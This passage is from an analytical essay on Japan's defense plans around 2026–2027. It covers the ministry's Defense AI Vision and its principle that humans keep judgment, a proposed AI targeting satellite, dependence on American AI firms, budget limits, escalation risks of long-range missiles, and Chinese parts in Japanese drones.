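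According to CCTV, the 2027 request also includes cheap attack drones built from civilian parts, research on arming unmanned submarines with long-range missiles, and an AI system to help commanders choose targets and assess the situation. The ministry also wants a "tactical AI satellite" to identify targets and guide missiles, with a first test in orbit in fiscal 2030 at the earliest.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi is revising Japan's three main security documents a year early, with the new versions due at the end of 2026. In April she asked her advisory panel to consider AI, drones and long wars, according to RIPS's *Preparing for the "Autonomy Era" of Maritime Security in East Asia* (2026). The ability to fight a long war is especially important to Takahashi's argument because he thinks China's best chance lies in a short one.

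### The Defense AI Vision

On November 27, 2026, the ministry published its Defense AI Vision. Under its cautious 2024 basic policy, people would identify a problem and then use AI to solve it. The new document is meant to change how the SDF fights. Kojima quotes Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi, who wants AI and data to connect the SDF's capabilities so that they work as a single force. Around 2000, Japanese planners wanted networks to do much the same.

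日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026) reports that the first of the document's five principles is that humans hold judgment and responsibility. The principle is easiest to apply at headquarters, where an officer can at least read the software's proposal before approving it. It will be harder to apply to the planned satellite. Shao Yongling, a military commentator on CCTV, explains that an ordinary reconnaissance satellite sends data to the ground, where people or computers analyze it and send instructions to the missile. The new type would analyze the data in orbit and could direct the missile itself. This would save time by removing the step at which a person could most easily intervene. Officers could still approve the target before launch, but a ship may move or a ferry may enter the area while the missile is in the air.

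China's military is interested in AI for similar reasons. Its 2019 defense white paper said "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, following "informationized" warfare, which is built on networks. Shao's comments are a small sample of Chinese views, and she was speaking on state television about a rival. She expects AI to speed up the work before a decision and stresses that Japan's planned headquarters system will leave people in control. In her view, Japan's main weakness is integration. It has no company able to build the largest AI models, so it has to adapt American ones, and it lacks the battlefield and reconnaissance data needed for training.

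The Japanese ministry partly agrees with her about dependence. Another of the Vision's principles is that Japan must be able to keep using the technology and data it needs on its own terms. The ministry wants to work more closely with American forces and doesn't want to build everything at home, but it does want enough expertise to test AI systems, improve them, switch suppliers or shut a system down. Kojima calls this a high bar, given how far American companies lead the market. Japan already relied on the American military's network, and with AI it also relies on private companies.

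### Money, people, escalation and parts

Japan's 2022 defense plans met opposition at home. According to a Parliament of Australia research paper, critics objected that the government was abandoning the customary limit on defense spending of 1 percent of GDP, raising taxes to pay for the increase, acquiring counterstrike capability and loosening the ban on arms exports. Takahashi had already answered the objection about cost in his chapter. Japan's actual defense outlays were about 6 trillion yen, so reaching 10 trillion would take another 4 trillion, or about 2.2 percent of total government spending in the pandemic year of 2020 and about 3.5 percent in 2019. He argued that a war would cost far more, and that the shock to financial markets could cause the insolvency that critics of the spending fear.

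The comparison with a war is fair only if the extra money makes war noticeably less likely, and he doesn't estimate that effect. He admits that the choice is between two risks, a fiscal crisis and a failure of deterrence, and leaves it to politicians. They seem to be compromising. Kojima cites a Kyodo report that the government may hold defense spending for the five years from 2027 to just under 60 trillion yen, although the ministry had estimated that 70 to 80 trillion was needed.

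Takahashi's chapter offers no solution to the shortage of people. He measures strength in yen, but a bigger budget doesn't increase the number of young people who could enlist. The ministry gives population decline as a reason for both unmanned systems and AI. That makes sense for office work, where under the Vision AI would handle translation and routine documents so that staff can concentrate on planning and command. It is less certain that combat units would need fewer people as long as each drone needs its own pilot.

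The most serious objection to long-range missiles is the risk of escalation, because if each side can destroy the other's aircraft on the ground, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Murano replies that a Japan with its own missiles would have more say over when and how the allies use force, and so could help to keep a war limited. Takahashi's chapter replies only indirectly, arguing that accepting "decisive inferiority" would itself raise the risk of war. Both may be right about deterrence in peacetime, but the incentive to shoot first would remain once a crisis had begun. Basing is also a problem. APLN's *Managing the post-INF Arms Competition in the Asia-Pacific* expects local resistance to American intermediate-range missiles, because protests had already helped to stop the land-based missile defense system Aegis Ashore.

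Japan's drones may also depend on China, the country they are meant to deter. Tsuchimoto warns that Chinese-made parts are an obstacle, and the title of his interview with 伊藤 raises the possibility that drones described as "30 percent domestic" are only assembled in Japan. China could cut off supplies in a crisis, just when Japan needed thousands of replacements. The Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies' *The Takaichi Doctrine* (2026) describes domestic mass production of small drones as a current government priority, for this kind of reason. But the ministry also wants its attack drones to be cheap and to use civilian parts, and the cheapest civilian parts often come from China. In his chapter Takahashi supports economic security and wants the West to regain its technological lead, though he had 5G networks in mind and does not discuss drone parts.
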